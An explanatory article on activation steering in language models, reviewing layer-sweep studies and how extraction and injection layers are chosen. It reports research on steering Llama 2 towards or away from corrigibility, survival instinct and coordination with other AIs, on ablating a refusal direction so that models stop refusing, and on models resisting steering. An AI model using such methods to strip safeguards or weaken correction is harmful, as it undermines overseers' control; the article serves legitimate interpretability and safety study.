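# Why middle layers of language models are most effective for activation steering

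## What is activation steering, and what does choosing a layer involve?

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves while it runs, without retraining it or rewording the prompt. The experimenter adds a fixed list of numbers, called the steering vector, to the model's internal state partway through its computation. A good vector shifts the model's output towards or away from some behaviour, such as flattery or refusal. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) built a steering vector by running a model on the word "Love", then on "Hate", and subtracting the second internal state from the first.

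Anyone who steers a language model has to choose the layer at which to add the steering vector. The model passes its internal state through dozens of layers in sequence, and the vector can be added at any of them.

### From tokens to scores

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model first converts each token of the input into a vector, the token's embedding (1,600 numbers in the largest GPT-2), and then sends that vector through a stack of L layers. A layer, or block, has two parts. Its attention part brings in information from earlier tokens in the text, and its feed-forward part then works on each token position separately. Each part adds its output to the running vector:

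h(0) = embedding of the token

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output of layer ℓ + feed-forward output of layer ℓ

The running vector h is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and is the only way layers pass information to one another. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so the stream at any depth is the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Whatever one layer adds stays available to every later layer unless one of them subtracts it.

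After the last layer, the model rescales h(L) and multiplies it by a final matrix, the unembedding, to get one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

### The steering step

Steering changes the stream at layer ℓ:

h(ℓ) ← h(ℓ) + αv

Here v is the steering vector and α is the coefficient, a single number that sets the strength of the steering. A positive α pushes the model towards the behaviour and a negative α pushes it away (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026, *Sweep Less, Steer More*). The later layers then run as usual on the altered stream.

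It helps to write out what arrives at the other end:

steered h(L) = original h(L) + αv + changes in the outputs of layers ℓ+1 to L

The term αv is the added vector, carried unchanged to the unembedding. The last term is the total change the vector causes in what the later layers add. This term is zero if the vector is added after the final layer. If the vector is added early, the term includes changes from nearly the whole network, which may amplify the vector's effect, leave it alone or cancel it. Much of the disagreement about depth is about this term.

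The commonest recipe for v is the difference in means. Take N prompts, each with one completion that shows the behaviour and one that does not. Run the model on both versions and record the residual stream at layer ℓ, giving a⁺ for the first and a⁻ for the second. Then average the differences:

v(ℓ) = (1/N) Σᵢ [aᵢ⁺(ℓ) − aᵢ⁻(ℓ)]

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) do this with multiple-choice questions in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. The two texts in a pair differ only in the last token, which is the letter of the chosen answer, and they record the activations at that token. Subtracting one set of activations from the other cancels whatever the two texts share. Averaging the differences over hundreds of questions then removes most of what is specific to any one question. It also removes most of the difference between the letters A and B, as long as the answer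 that shows the behaviour is A about as often as B.

The prompts do not have to come in matched pairs. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) average the residual stream over a set of harmful instructions and subtract its average over an unrelated set of harmless ones.

Besides choosing a layer, researchers must choose at which tokens to add the vector. Panickssery and colleagues add it at every token after the user's prompt, while Arditi and colleagues add it at every token, including those in the prompt.

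### Where the vector comes from and where it goes

So far, ℓ has stood for both the extraction layer, whose activations go into the formula for v, and the injection layer, where the experimenter adds v to the stream. Most studies use the same layer for both, but the arithmetic doesn't require this, since the stream has the same number of dimensions at every depth and a vector from one layer can be added at any other.

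*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) uses different layers for deriving and injecting steering vectors in Llama-3.3-70B, a model with 80 layers. The vectors come from a sparse autoencoder (an auxiliary network that splits activations into many separate features) trained on layer 50, and they are injected at layer 33.

Adding a vector also differs from directional ablation, which removes a direction from the stream:

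h ← h − (h · r̂) r̂

where r̂ is the direction scaled to length 1 and h · r̂ measures how much of it the stream currently contains. Take a toy stream with only two dimensions, h = (3, 4), and let r̂ = (1, 0). Adding 2r̂ gives (5, 4). Ablating r̂ gives (0, 4). Addition moves every input by the same amount whatever the stream held before, whereas ablation takes out exactly as much as it finds.

Arditi and colleagues add their vector at only one layer, but they ablate the direction at every layer and token position so that no later layer can restore it. This kind of ablation therefore has no injection depth. The best layer reported for such an ablation is the layer from which the direction was taken.

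### Two ways of reading a layer

Arguments about why some layers steer better than others lean on two tools that read the residual stream without changing it.

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict some property from the activations of one layer. To build one, a researcher runs the model on labelled texts (angry and joyful ones, for example), saves the stream at layer ℓ, fits a classifier such as a logistic regression, and checks its accuracy on texts it has not seen. Repeating this at each layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth. The classifier's weights form a vector perpendicular to the boundary between the two classes, and *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reuses such vectors for steering. However, a course text from the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, cautions that a probe needs a preset list of labels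 and may not reflect how the model does its own task. High accuracy at a layer shows that a linear classifier can pick up the information there, but not that later layers use it. Steering is one way to test whether they do.

The logit lens applies the unembedding to the stream at an intermediate layer, as though the remaining layers were missing, to show which tokens would score highest at that point. It needs no training. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*. The post's explanation for why it works is that layers add to the stream instead of replacing it, which tends to keep the whole network in one set of coordinates. However, representations may still be rotated, shifted or stretched from layer to layer, according to the documentation of the Tuned Lens, a later variant that fits a correction for each layer. Gibberish at layer 8 could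 therefore mean that the model has not yet formed a prediction, or that the prediction is in coordinates the unembedding does not match. The lens is also less useful for behaviours such as sycophancy, which no single token represents, than for those it can track through a token such as "joy".

### A layer sweep, with invented numbers

A layer sweep is an experiment that repeats the same steering at each layer in turn and compares the effects. In an invented example, a researcher wants to make a 32-layer model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with whatever the user believes. She has 50 test questions with two answers each, one sycophantic and one not. Without steering, the model gives the sycophantic answer an average probability of 0.40. At each of five layers in turn, she computes a difference-in-means vector, adds it at that layer with α = 1, and measures the average again.

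| Layer (invented data) | Relative depth | Probability of the sycophantic answer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.41 | +0.01 |
| 9 | 0.28 | 0.48 | +0.08 |
| 14 | 0.44 | 0.65 | +0.25 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.54 | +0.14 |
| 28 | 0.88 | 0.43 | +0.03 |

The largest effect is at layer 14. Relative depth is the layer's number divided by the number of layers, so the peak is at a relative depth of 14/32, or 0.44. With only five layers tested, the real peak could be anywhere between layers 9 and 20, which is why proper sweeps include most or all layers.

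This small table depends on choices that she could have made differently. She held α at 1, but a difference-in-means vector can be much longer at one layer than at another, and so can the stream it is added to, so the same α may make a small change at layer 4 and a large one at layer 28. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) handles this by scaling v to length 1 and adding α‖h‖v, where ‖h‖ is the current length of the stream. An α of 0.12 then adds a vector 12% as long as the stream at every layer. Hundia and colleagues vary the strength as well as the layer. Their full search covers 22 layers and five coefficients, or 110 steered runs for one behaviour in one model.

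She also assumed one injection layer for all 50 questions. Some experimenters inject at several layers at once, as Wang and colleagues do with four layers in part of their work. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes fixing the layers once per task as current practice, but proposes a method that picks them separately for each input.

### What "layer 14" refers to

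Layer numbers are hard to compare across models because models have different numbers of layers. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) gives the example of layer 24, which is 86% of the way through Qwen2.5-7B but 71% of the way through Ministral-3-8B. Using relative depth solves this problem, but relative depth still depends on how each study numbers its layers, which varies in two ways.

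Researchers number layers differently. Arditi and colleagues count from 1, while most software counts from 0, as does *interpreting GPT*, where the 48 layers of the largest GPT-2 run from 0 to 47. Researchers also differ in whether they add the vector before or after a layer. Turner and colleagues add it to the input of layer ℓ, before the block runs, while others add it to the output. Programming tools support both. For example, *how to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines*, a tutorial for the TransformerLens library, shows separate entries for the residual stream before and after each layer.

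In a 32-layer model, then, an injection "at layer 14" can mean any of these:

| Convention | Layers already run at the point of injection | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Count from 1, inject before the layer | 13 | 0.41 |
| Count from 1, inject after the layer | 14 | 0.44 |
| Count from 0, inject before the layer | 14 | 0.44 |
| Count from 0, inject after the layer | 15 | 0.47 |

The invented sweep numbered layers from 1 and injected after the layer, so the layer number divided by L is exactly the share of layers that have run. The extremes in the table are two layers apart, which is 0.06 of the depth here, 0.17 in a 12-layer model and 0.025 in an 80-layer one. An error of this size will not turn a middle peak into a late one in a large model, but it can easily create or hide a difference between two models whose reported peaks are 0.44 and 0.47.

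Papers also use different denominators when they express a layer's position as a fraction of the model's depth. Wang and colleagues divide by the highest layer index instead of the number of layers. In their 28-layer model, numbered 0 to 27, index 27 becomes 1.00 and index 20 becomes 0.74. Dividing by 28 would put index 20 at 0.71, or at 0.75 if the layers were numbered from 1, since it would then be layer 21.

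Off-by-one errors can also occur in the experiment itself. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the manual for a widely used model library, explains that the list of hidden states a model returns has one entry per layer, which may be preceded by an entry for the output of the embeddings. If the embedding entry is included, entry 14 of the list (counting from 0) is the stream after 14 layers, but the layer with index 14 in the code is the fifteenth. Someone who takes v from entry 14 and adds it to the output of the layer with index 14 has therefore extracted at one layer and injected at the next, probably without meaning to.

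### The puzzle

In published sweeps, steering tends to work best at intermediate layers, much as in the invented sweep, but this does not follow from the steering equation. Steering could have worked best at early layers, where the vector has the most layers to act through, or at late layers, where it is closest to the output and the fewest layers remain to undo it.

There are several possible explanations for why steering works best in the middle layers. The first layers may not have formed the abstract concepts the vector is meant to express, or the last layers may come too late because the next token is nearly decided. Part of the peak may also come from the procedure, since a fixed coefficient α steers more strongly at some depths than others and the quality of v depends on the layer it came from. These explanations can all be partly true, but they make different predictions. If early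 steering fails because early layers yield poor vectors, then a vector extracted from a middle layer should work better at an early layer than one extracted from that early layer. If the coefficient is responsible, tuning α separately at each layer should flatten the curve of steering effectiveness across layers.

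## What did the first layer sweeps find?

Turner and colleagues write of their method, activation addition, that "intervening at the middle layers is most effective". They cite two earlier papers to support this, but neither compares layers for this kind of steering. Turner and colleagues' own layer sweep peaks only an eighth of the way into the model. A sweep by Panickssery and colleagues, who steered seven behaviours in two Llama 2 models, fits the claim much better.

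### What the two earlier papers measured

In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) tested whether adding one vector could make a model write a chosen sentence word for word. They used the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers and 117 million parameters. For each target sentence, they started with a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent to raise the probability the model gave to that sentence. They then gave the model only the finished vector and a start-of-sentence marker, and generated text by always choosing the most probable next token.

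They scored the result with BLEU-4, which measures how many runs of up to four words two texts share. A perfect copy scores 100. The targets came from film dialogue, books, news and Wikipedia, and ranged from 5 to 128 words.

They tried two injection points in every layer, one after the attention part and one after the feed-forward part. They also tried the embedding and the point just before the unembedding. These are some of the scores when they added the vector at every token, with layers counted from 0:

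| Injection point | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|
| Embedding | 33.99 |
| Layer 0, after attention | 33.25 |
| Layer 0, after feed-forward | 97.68 |
| Layer 1, after feed-forward | 99.54 |
| Layers 2 to 7, either point | 99.62 to 100 |
| Layer 9, after feed-forward | 98.61 |
| Layer 10, after feed-forward | 95.24 |
| Layer 11, after attention | 86.04 |
| Layer 11, after feed-forward | 6.29 |
| Just before the unembedding | 6.72 |

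Subramani and colleagues note in their appendix that any layer except the first and the last gives nearly perfect recovery. Recovery drops steeply at those two layers, but there is no clear peak between them. The shorter table in the main text gives single-layer results only for layers 6 and 7, alongside results for the embedding and the point before the unembedding. Readers who saw only that table would conclude that the middle is best, which is also how Subramani and colleagues summarise their findings.

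The late edge is expected from the steering equation. When no layers remain to process the vector, it changes each token's score by the same amount at every position, apart from the final rescaling. This constant preference for certain words can't determine their order. Subramani and colleagues give a similar reason, that the model has very little capacity above that point.

They suspect that injection at the embedding fails because the embedding holds only low-level information. If so, a little processing is enough to fix this in GPT-2, since recovery is already at 97.68 by the end of layer 0.

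Recovering a sentence also differs from making a model more sycophantic, because the vector has to make the model produce one exact text. Gradient descent fits the vector, including its length, separately at each injection point, so the scores come close to measuring what a well-chosen vector can do at each depth. At layer 6, recovery was worse when the researchers shuffled the words of the target sentences, and worse still when they used random tokens, so the method also relies on what GPT-2 has learned about English.

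Two other experiments in the same paper are closer to the later idea of steering. In one, Subramani and colleagues compared the vectors of different sentences. The similarity between two vectors tracked human ratings of similarity in meaning best for vectors fitted at layer 7, with a rank correlation of 0.52. This result favours the middle layers, but it concerns what the vectors encode rather than how strongly they steer.

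In the other experiment, they averaged the vectors of 100 positive restaurant reviews and subtracted the average for 100 negative ones. Adding 1.5 times this difference to the vector for "the desserts were very bland" made GPT-2 write that the desserts were very tasty. This is nearly the difference-in-means method, and they report results only for layer 7.

The other paper that Turner and colleagues cite, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), studies a network of 15 convolutional layers, not a language model. The network takes a picture of a maze as input and chooses a move. Other researchers had trained it by reinforcement learning to reach a piece of cheese, which was always near the top-right corner during training. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to the corner anyway.

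Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activations in a maze with cheese and subtracted its activations in the same maze without cheese. Across 100 mazes, subtracting this "cheese vector" while the network ran made it much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding the vector had no effect. A second vector, for the top-right corner, worked only when they added it. They could often redirect the network by changing one of the 32,768 activations at that point in the network.

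All of these interventions took place about halfway through the network, where the researchers had found 11 channels that track the position of the cheese. The experiments show that intervening there works in this network, but they don't show that the middle works best, because they don't compare it with earlier or later layers. The paper also isn't an independent source for the rule, since three of its authors (Turner, Mini and MacDiarmid) also worked on activation addition.

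### A topic vector that peaks near the start

Turner and colleagues ran their own sweep on GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers. They subtracted the model's activations on a blank prompt from its activations on the word "weddings", then added the difference with a coefficient of 1 while the model continued the sentence "I went up to my friend and said". For each injection layer they tested, they generated 200 completions of 40 tokens and counted the wedding-related words.

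The steering vector already worked at the first layer, where the residual stream contains only the embedding. Its effect grew until layer 6 and then declined. At layer 6, more than 90% of the completions were about weddings, compared with about 2% without steering.

Turner and colleagues count layers from 0, so when the vector enters at layer 6, six of the 48 layers have run. This is a relative depth of 0.125, equivalent to layer 4 of a 32-layer model. It's hard to call this the middle, and they don't explain how it fits with their statement that middle layers are most effective.

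Their statement may rest on their wider experience of tuning. For most of their vectors they searched over layers and coefficients together, and their usual range was layers 6 to 24. Here are five of the vectors they present as successes, with the pair of prompts behind each:

| First prompt | Second prompt | Layer | Relative depth | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to praise | Intent to hurt | 6 | 0.13 | 15 |
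| I NEVER talk about people getting hurt | I talk about people getting hurt | 15 | 0.31 | 4 |
| Anger | Calm | 20 | 0.42 | 10 |
| Bush did 9/11 because | (blank) | 23 | 0.48 | 1 |
| The Eiffel Tower is in Rome | The Eiffel Tower is in France | 24 | 0.50 | 10 |

These layers range from an eighth of the way through the model to halfway, and three of the five are in what most people would call the middle. But Turner and colleagues started their search at layer 6 and usually stopped at layer 24 of 48, so they could have missed a better layer outside that range. The table shows where they found vectors that work, which is weaker evidence than a sweep.

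They also report that a "Love" vector works best at layer 6 and the "more abstract" conspiracy vector at layer 23. If that holds up, no single layer is best for every vector, even within one model. In their other experiments with the wedding vector, they often used layer 16, a third of the way through the model, rather than the layer where their sweep had peaked.

The wedding sweep used only one vector, one coefficient, one opening sentence and one random seed. Turner and colleagues chose the opening because it gave GPT-2-XL an opportunity to bring up weddings. Counting words is also a lenient test, since a completion that repeats "wedding" in broken English scores well. In one of their failed examples, with a related vector at layer 20 and a coefficient of 100, the model kept mentioning the wedding while its sentences became incoherent. The sweep shows the depth at which GPT-2-XL most readily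 mentions a topic, but gives little information about the quality of the text.

"Weddings" is also an unusual target because the model has a token for it, unlike refusal or sycophancy. The token's embedding alone may give later layers information they can use, which would explain why the vector works when added before the first layer.

Turner and colleagues repeated some of the wedding experiments in GPT-J-6B, a 28-layer model, at layers 6 and 16 (relative depths of 0.21 and 0.57). They measured how much steering improved or worsened the model's predictions of wedding-related and unrelated text, and described the effects at the two layers as similar. This is mild evidence that, for some measures, the choice of layer matters less than a specific recommendation like "layer 6" suggests.

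### Seven behaviours with a common peak

Panickssery and colleagues ran a broader sweep for their method, contrastive activation addition. (Many later papers cite this work as Rimsky et al., after the first author's earlier surname.) They used the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, which have 32 and 40 layers, and steered seven behaviours:

- coordinating with other AI systems
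- corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction from humans
- hallucination
- myopic reward, or preferring a small reward now to a larger one later
- survival instinct
- sycophancy
- refusal

In a typical corrigibility question, the model is told that its developers would like it to use more slang and is asked whether it consents, with option A for yes and option B for no. The researchers computed each vector from 290 to 1,000 such questions and held out 50 more per behaviour for testing. At every layer, they added the vector with a coefficient of 1 and then −1, and measured how the model's answers to the 50 questions changed. This gave 448 steered settings in the smaller model and 560 in the larger one.

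In the 7B model, the effect was largest at layer 13 and the layers next to it. In the 13B model, the best layer was usually 14 or 15. These layers are at relative depths of 0.41 in the 7B model and 0.35 to 0.38 in the 13B model. If the layer numbers start from 0 and the vector is added after the layer, the depths are 0.44 and 0.38 to 0.40.

Panickssery and colleagues plot one curve per behaviour, and the curves peak at similar layers in both models. This agreement is the best evidence in the early literature for the rule of thumb, because the seven vectors came from separate sets of questions on different subjects and nothing in the method forced them to work best at similar layers. The researchers did use the same coefficients at every layer, though, and acknowledge that this could have skewed the result. The exact layer number is less certain than the general location. Fifty questions per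 behaviour are too few to separate layer 13 from its neighbours with much confidence, and the researchers use layer 13 for some experiments in the 13B model and layer 14 for others.

The size of the effect varies a lot between behaviours. These are the average probabilities that the 7B model gave to the answer showing the behaviour, with steering at layer 13:

| Behaviour | Coefficient −1 | No steering | Coefficient +1 | Gap between +1 and −1 |
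|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Corrigibility | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Hallucination | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Myopic reward | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Survival instinct | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Sycophancy | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| Refusal | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.47 |

Steering at layer 13 raises the share of corrigible answers the model chooses from 20% to 90%. It has very little effect on sycophancy, and adding the vector makes the model slightly *less* sycophantic than no steering. The same happens at layer 13 in the 13B model, where sycophancy falls from 0.63 without steering to 0.60 with the vector added. Sycophancy has its own curve in the sweep, but the effect is weak even at its best layer, so it supports a common peak less than corrigibility or refusal does.

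Panickssery and colleagues also used the same 50 questions to choose the layer and to measure the effect. Picking the best of 32 layers this way will inflate the result a little, but could hardly produce gaps of 0.5 or more.

The multiple-choice format raises a more serious doubt. All seven vectors come from the difference in activations between answering with one letter and answering with the other, and the test measures the probability of a letter. The shared peak could therefore partly reflect where Llama 2 computes its answer to a two-option question, rather than where it represents behaviors such as corrigibility or refusal.

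The same paper contains a partial check on this. The researchers made their test questions open-ended (for sycophancy they wrote new ones) and had GPT-4 rate how much of the behaviour the 7B model's answers showed, on a scale from 0 to 10. At layer 13, changing the coefficient from −1 to +1 raised the average rating from 0.20 to 4.38 for myopic reward and from 2.30 to 4.70 for corrigibility, so these vectors clearly do more than change answer letters.

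Steering for refusal moved the multiple-choice probability from 0.42 to 0.89 but barely changed the rating, which was 4.60 with the vector subtracted and 4.62 with it added. For sycophancy, the rating rose from 0.26 to 1.26, in the right direction throughout, although steering had barely worked on the multiple-choice questions.

A vector's effect on multiple-choice answers thus doesn't reliably predict its effect on free text, at least at this layer. Panickssery and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to choose the layer, then used the same layer for open-ended questions. Layer 13 may also be best for open-ended answers, but they didn't test that in their main sweep.

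### How wide does "middle" have to be?

Put side by side, the sweeps place the best layer as follows:

| Sweep | Model and number of layers | Target | Best layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subramani and colleagues | GPT-2, 12 | An exact sentence | Little difference from 2 to 7 | About 0.2 to 0.7 |
| Turner and colleagues | GPT-2-XL, 48 | Talk of weddings | 6 | 0.13 |
| Panickssery and colleagues | Llama 2 7B Chat, 32 | Seven behaviours | 13 | 0.41 |
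| Panickssery and colleagues | Llama 2 13B Chat, 40 | Seven behaviours | Usually 14 or 15 | 0.35 to 0.38 |

A band that covers both the wedding vector and the Llama 2 behaviours has to run from 0.13 to 0.41 of the model's depth, or to 0.44 under the other way of numbering layers. That is layers 4 to 14 in a 32-layer model and layers 10 to 35 in an 80-layer model. The band spans almost a third of the network and stops short of the halfway point. If "middle" means the middle third of the layers, the wedding vector falls well outside it and the 13B model's layer 14 is only just inside.

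Without the wedding vector, the range is much narrower, from 0.35 to 0.44, which is better described as somewhat before halfway than as the middle. But this range comes from two models in the same family, steered by one team with one set of questions.

The sweeps' results are most consistent for the late layers. No sweep peaked in the second half of the model, and sentence recovery stays near perfect well past halfway but collapses at the very end. The results are much less consistent for the early layers. The wedding vector works when added before the first layer, but an optimised sentence vector does badly at the embedding and very well one layer later. In Llama 2, the best results come only after about a dozen layers.

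These experiments can't isolate the cause of the difference. The models range from a small text predictor to chat assistants with further training, and the targets range from a single word to a disposition. The scores also differ, since a model can mention weddings in many ways but can match a target sentence in only one.

The studies also obtained their vectors differently, which may affect the shape of the curves most. Turner et al. and Panickssery et al. took a new vector from each layer they steered, so a poor result at an early layer may only reflect a poor vector. Subramani et al. avoided this problem by fitting a vector to each injection point, and they found a plateau across most of the network where the other two teams found peaks. Their task was too different for a firm comparison, but the result suggests that early layers may respond well to steering when the vector is good.

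## Is the best layer for finding a direction also the best layer for adding it?

The sweeps by Turner and colleagues and by Panickssery and colleagues varied the extraction and injection layers together. A peak at layer 13 could therefore mean that layer 13 yields the best vector, that it is the best place to add one, or both.

A 32-layer model has 1,024 (32 × 32) possible pairs of extraction and injection layers, but an ordinary sweep tests only the 32 pairs in which both layers are the same. The few results from other pairs suggest that early and late layers are less effective than middle layers for different reasons. Early layers seem to yield poor vectors but respond well to good ones from other layers, while late layers respond poorly even to a vector that works elsewhere.

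### One vector added at many layers

Panickssery and colleagues took vectors for the behaviours they studied from a single layer of Llama 2 7B Chat, layer 13, and added them at other layers. The vectors still worked, and at some earlier layers they had a larger effect than at layer 13. The effect dropped steeply around layer 17, a little past halfway through the model.

Their ordinary sweep had peaked around layer 13, but the layer-13 vector did best when added at earlier layers, so it must also have beaten the vectors computed at those layers. We'd expect this if early steering fails because early layers yield poor vectors. It also agrees with the plateau that Subramani and colleagues found in GPT-2 when they fitted a vector to each injection point.

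Poor extraction can't explain the drop around layer 17, because the same vector works at layer 13. Two results also make it less likely that the vector fails because later layers represent the behaviour along a different direction. In the ordinary sweep, the later layers' own vectors also did worse than layer 13's. Panickssery and colleagues also found that the vectors' directions change more slowly across layers in the second half of the model than in the first, so a mismatch should be less of a problem there.

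The steering equation helps to explain why a vector can work before the layer it came from. Suppose we add the layer-13 vector after layer 5. By the time the stream leaves layer 13, it contains:

steered h(13) = original h(13) + αv(13) + changes in the outputs of layers 6 to 13

The first two terms are exactly what we'd get by adding the vector at layer 13. The last term is the change that the early injection causes in the outputs of layers 6 to 13, which may help or hurt. An early injection therefore includes the later one, unless the layers in between cancel it. The reverse isn't true, since a vector added after layer 20 can't affect what layers 14 to 20 compute.

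Some of the advantage at early layers may come from the vector's size relative to the residual stream. The stream's norm tends to grow exponentially with depth, and Panickssery and colleagues did not rescale their vectors to correct for this. A layer-13 vector is therefore probably longer than a layer-7 vector, and the stream it is added to at layer 7 is smaller than the one at layer 13.

If the stream grew by 10% per layer (an invented figure), the layer-13 vector would be 1.8 times as large relative to the stream at layer 7 as at layer 13, and 0.7 times as large at layer 17. That could easily explain a somewhat stronger effect at layer 7, but not a steep drop around layer 17, because the vector's relative size would fall by only 9% per layer.

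Panickssery and colleagues suggest that by about layer 17 the model has already used the relevant information in later processing, so changing it no longer has the same effect. If they scored this test with the same two-option questions as their sweeps, the effect might instead drop because Llama 2's choice of answer letter is already fixed by then. They also tried only the layer-13 vectors at other layers, so we can't tell from this experiment which extraction layer is best. A vector from layer 11 or layer 16 might work even better at layer 7.

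### Early vectors added late

Turner and colleagues tested part of a column to rule out a trivial explanation for why their method works. The residual stream at layer 20 still contains the original word embeddings, so the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector might work only because it includes the embedding of "Anger" minus the embedding of "Calm". If so, the first 20 layers of GPT-2-XL would contribute nothing, and steering would amount to adding an extra word to the prompt.

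They kept the injection at layer 20 and changed where the vector came from:

| Source of the vector | Effect when added at layer 20 |
|---|---|
| Embedding, before layer 0 | Very little anger, if any |
| Just before layer 2 | Insults in some samples, "you're a very nice person" in others |
| Just before layer 20 | Angry completions |

Turner and colleagues conclude that layers 0 and 1 already do much of the processing that makes the vector useful, although the layer-2 vector was weaker than the normal one. This fits the idea that the earliest layers produce poor vectors.

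The test was informal, since they judged anger by reading completions rather than scoring them. They also note that residual stream vectors are much shorter in the earliest layers than at layer 20, with a large jump in length between layers 0 and 2. The embedding vector may therefore have failed because it was too short rather than because it lacked the right content. Lengthening it to match the layer-20 vector would help distinguish these explanations.

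In the wedding sweep, by contrast, a vector made from embeddings did work when added before the first layer. The topic and coefficient were different, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. But both make sense if the early layers have to turn an embedding into something the later layers can use, because a vector added at layer 20 misses that processing.

Turner and colleagues also compared the wedding vector with simply putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence. They measured perplexity, a score that is lower when the model predicts a text better, and divided it by the perplexity of the unmodified model:

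| Text | Steering vector | Word in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| About weddings | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| About other things | 0.994 | 1.132 |

Inserting the extra word and adding the vector improved the model's predictions of wedding text by a similar amount. But the word made its predictions of unrelated text 13% worse, while the vector barely changed them. Steering with a vector from inside the network therefore has a different effect from inserting its word at the input.

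### Seventeen layers before the source

A more recent paper, *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, examines how models recover from steering. The researchers ask a model an ordinary question while steering it towards an unrelated topic. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes breaks off with a phrase like "wait, that's not right" and returns to the question, even though the steering is still active.

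The vectors for this model came from layer 50 (relative depth 0.63), but the researchers report "higher-quality results" from adding them at layer 33 (relative depth 0.41). They suggest that adding them earlier leaves more layers to process the disturbance and perhaps correct it.

As in Llama 2, the vectors worked when added at an earlier layer than the one they came from, this time 17 layers earlier. But this is weak evidence that layer 33 is the best place to steer. The researchers chose it after seeing results, which they acknowledge could introduce bias. They also wanted a layer where recovery was easy to observe. Recovery means that the steering has partly failed, so a layer chosen for studying it could be a poor choice for someone who wants the steering to last.

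Their results also don't show how much strength each layer needs. They adjusted the strength separately for each vector until the model's first attempt at an answer scored about 30 out of 100. This makes sense for comparing recoveries, but it removes the differences in strength that a layer sweep would measure.

They chose the layer for Gemma-2-27B in a similar way. Autoencoders were available at layers 10, 22 and 34. The researchers ran their experiments at layers 22 and 34 and kept layer 22 because it produced more recoveries. They again changed the extraction and injection layers together.

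The choice of layer also affects the paper's main comparison. Llama-3.3-70B recovered in 3.8% of responses and every smaller model in under 1%. But the 70B model received its vectors at a relative depth of 0.41, while the others received theirs between 0.48 and 0.62. If earlier injection makes recovery easier, as the researchers suggest, some of the gap could come from the choice of layer.

### What the refusal layer was chosen for

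In their refusal study, Arditi and colleagues search over layers for a direction, and they score each candidate partly by an intervention that has no injection layer. The search is therefore not a layer sweep for steering, though it is easy to misread as one.

For each of 13 chat models, Arditi and colleagues computed a difference-in-means vector at every layer and at several token positions. These positions are the chat template's tokens between the user's instruction and the model's reply. A 40-layer model with five such tokens would give 200 candidates. They excluded candidates from the last fifth of the network, which would leave 160.

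They then score the candidates on a separate set of instructions. A good candidate must reduce refusals when its direction is removed and cause refusals when it is added, while otherwise changing the model as little as possible. The search returns one vector per model, and the layer it comes from differs between models.

Removal applies at every layer, so only the extraction layer varies between candidates. It also depends only on a vector's direction, not its length, so dose is not a problem. This part of the score therefore compares extraction layers fairly cleanly. The part based on addition puts each vector back at the layer it came from, so, like an ordinary sweep, it doesn't separate the effects of extraction and injection.

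If the search picks layer 14, the difference between harmful and harmless instructions at that layer lies along a direction that matters for refusal in the network as a whole. Adding the vector at that one layer is also enough to make a model refuse harmless requests. In one example, Gemma 7B declines to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

But it doesn't follow that layer 14 determines whether the model refuses, since the information could have formed earlier and just be easier to isolate there. It also doesn't follow that layer 14 is the best place to add the vector. Testing that would require adding the same vector at other layers, as Panickssery and colleagues did with theirs.

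The search is also poor evidence against late layers. It can't select a direction from the last fifth of the network, however well that direction works, which partly explains why no very late layer wins. And because the search combines several criteria and token positions, the winning layer might not rank first on any one of them.

### Good reading, weak steering

We can also separate finding a direction from using it by measuring how well each layer's direction detects a concept, without steering. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) do this in *Representation Engineering* for concepts including honesty, emotion and risk. They show a model pairs of texts that differ in the concept and ask it to consider how much of the concept each text contains. At each layer, they subtract one text's activations from the other's and find the direction along which these differences vary most (the first principal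 component), which they call the reading vector. They score a new text by taking the dot product of its activations with this vector.

To find a reading vector for honesty, "Representation Engineering" instructs the model to be honest or dishonest and records its activations as it answers. The vector tells the two conditions apart in more than 90% of new examples. The paper's lie detector adds up the scores from the middle 20 layers, where reading worked best.

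Accuracy varies across layers differently for other concepts. For utility, meaning how desirable a situation is, the best depth depends on the token. Accuracy is high in the middle layers at the word "happiness" in the question, but in both middle and later layers at the question's last token. Panickssery and colleagues summarise the emotion results similarly, saying that the representations emerge in middle and later layers.

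Risk is an exception. Zou and colleagues read probability and utility separately in the 13B Llama 2 chat model, combined them into an estimate of risk, and compared it with the risk they read directly. The two estimates matched most clearly in the earlier layers.

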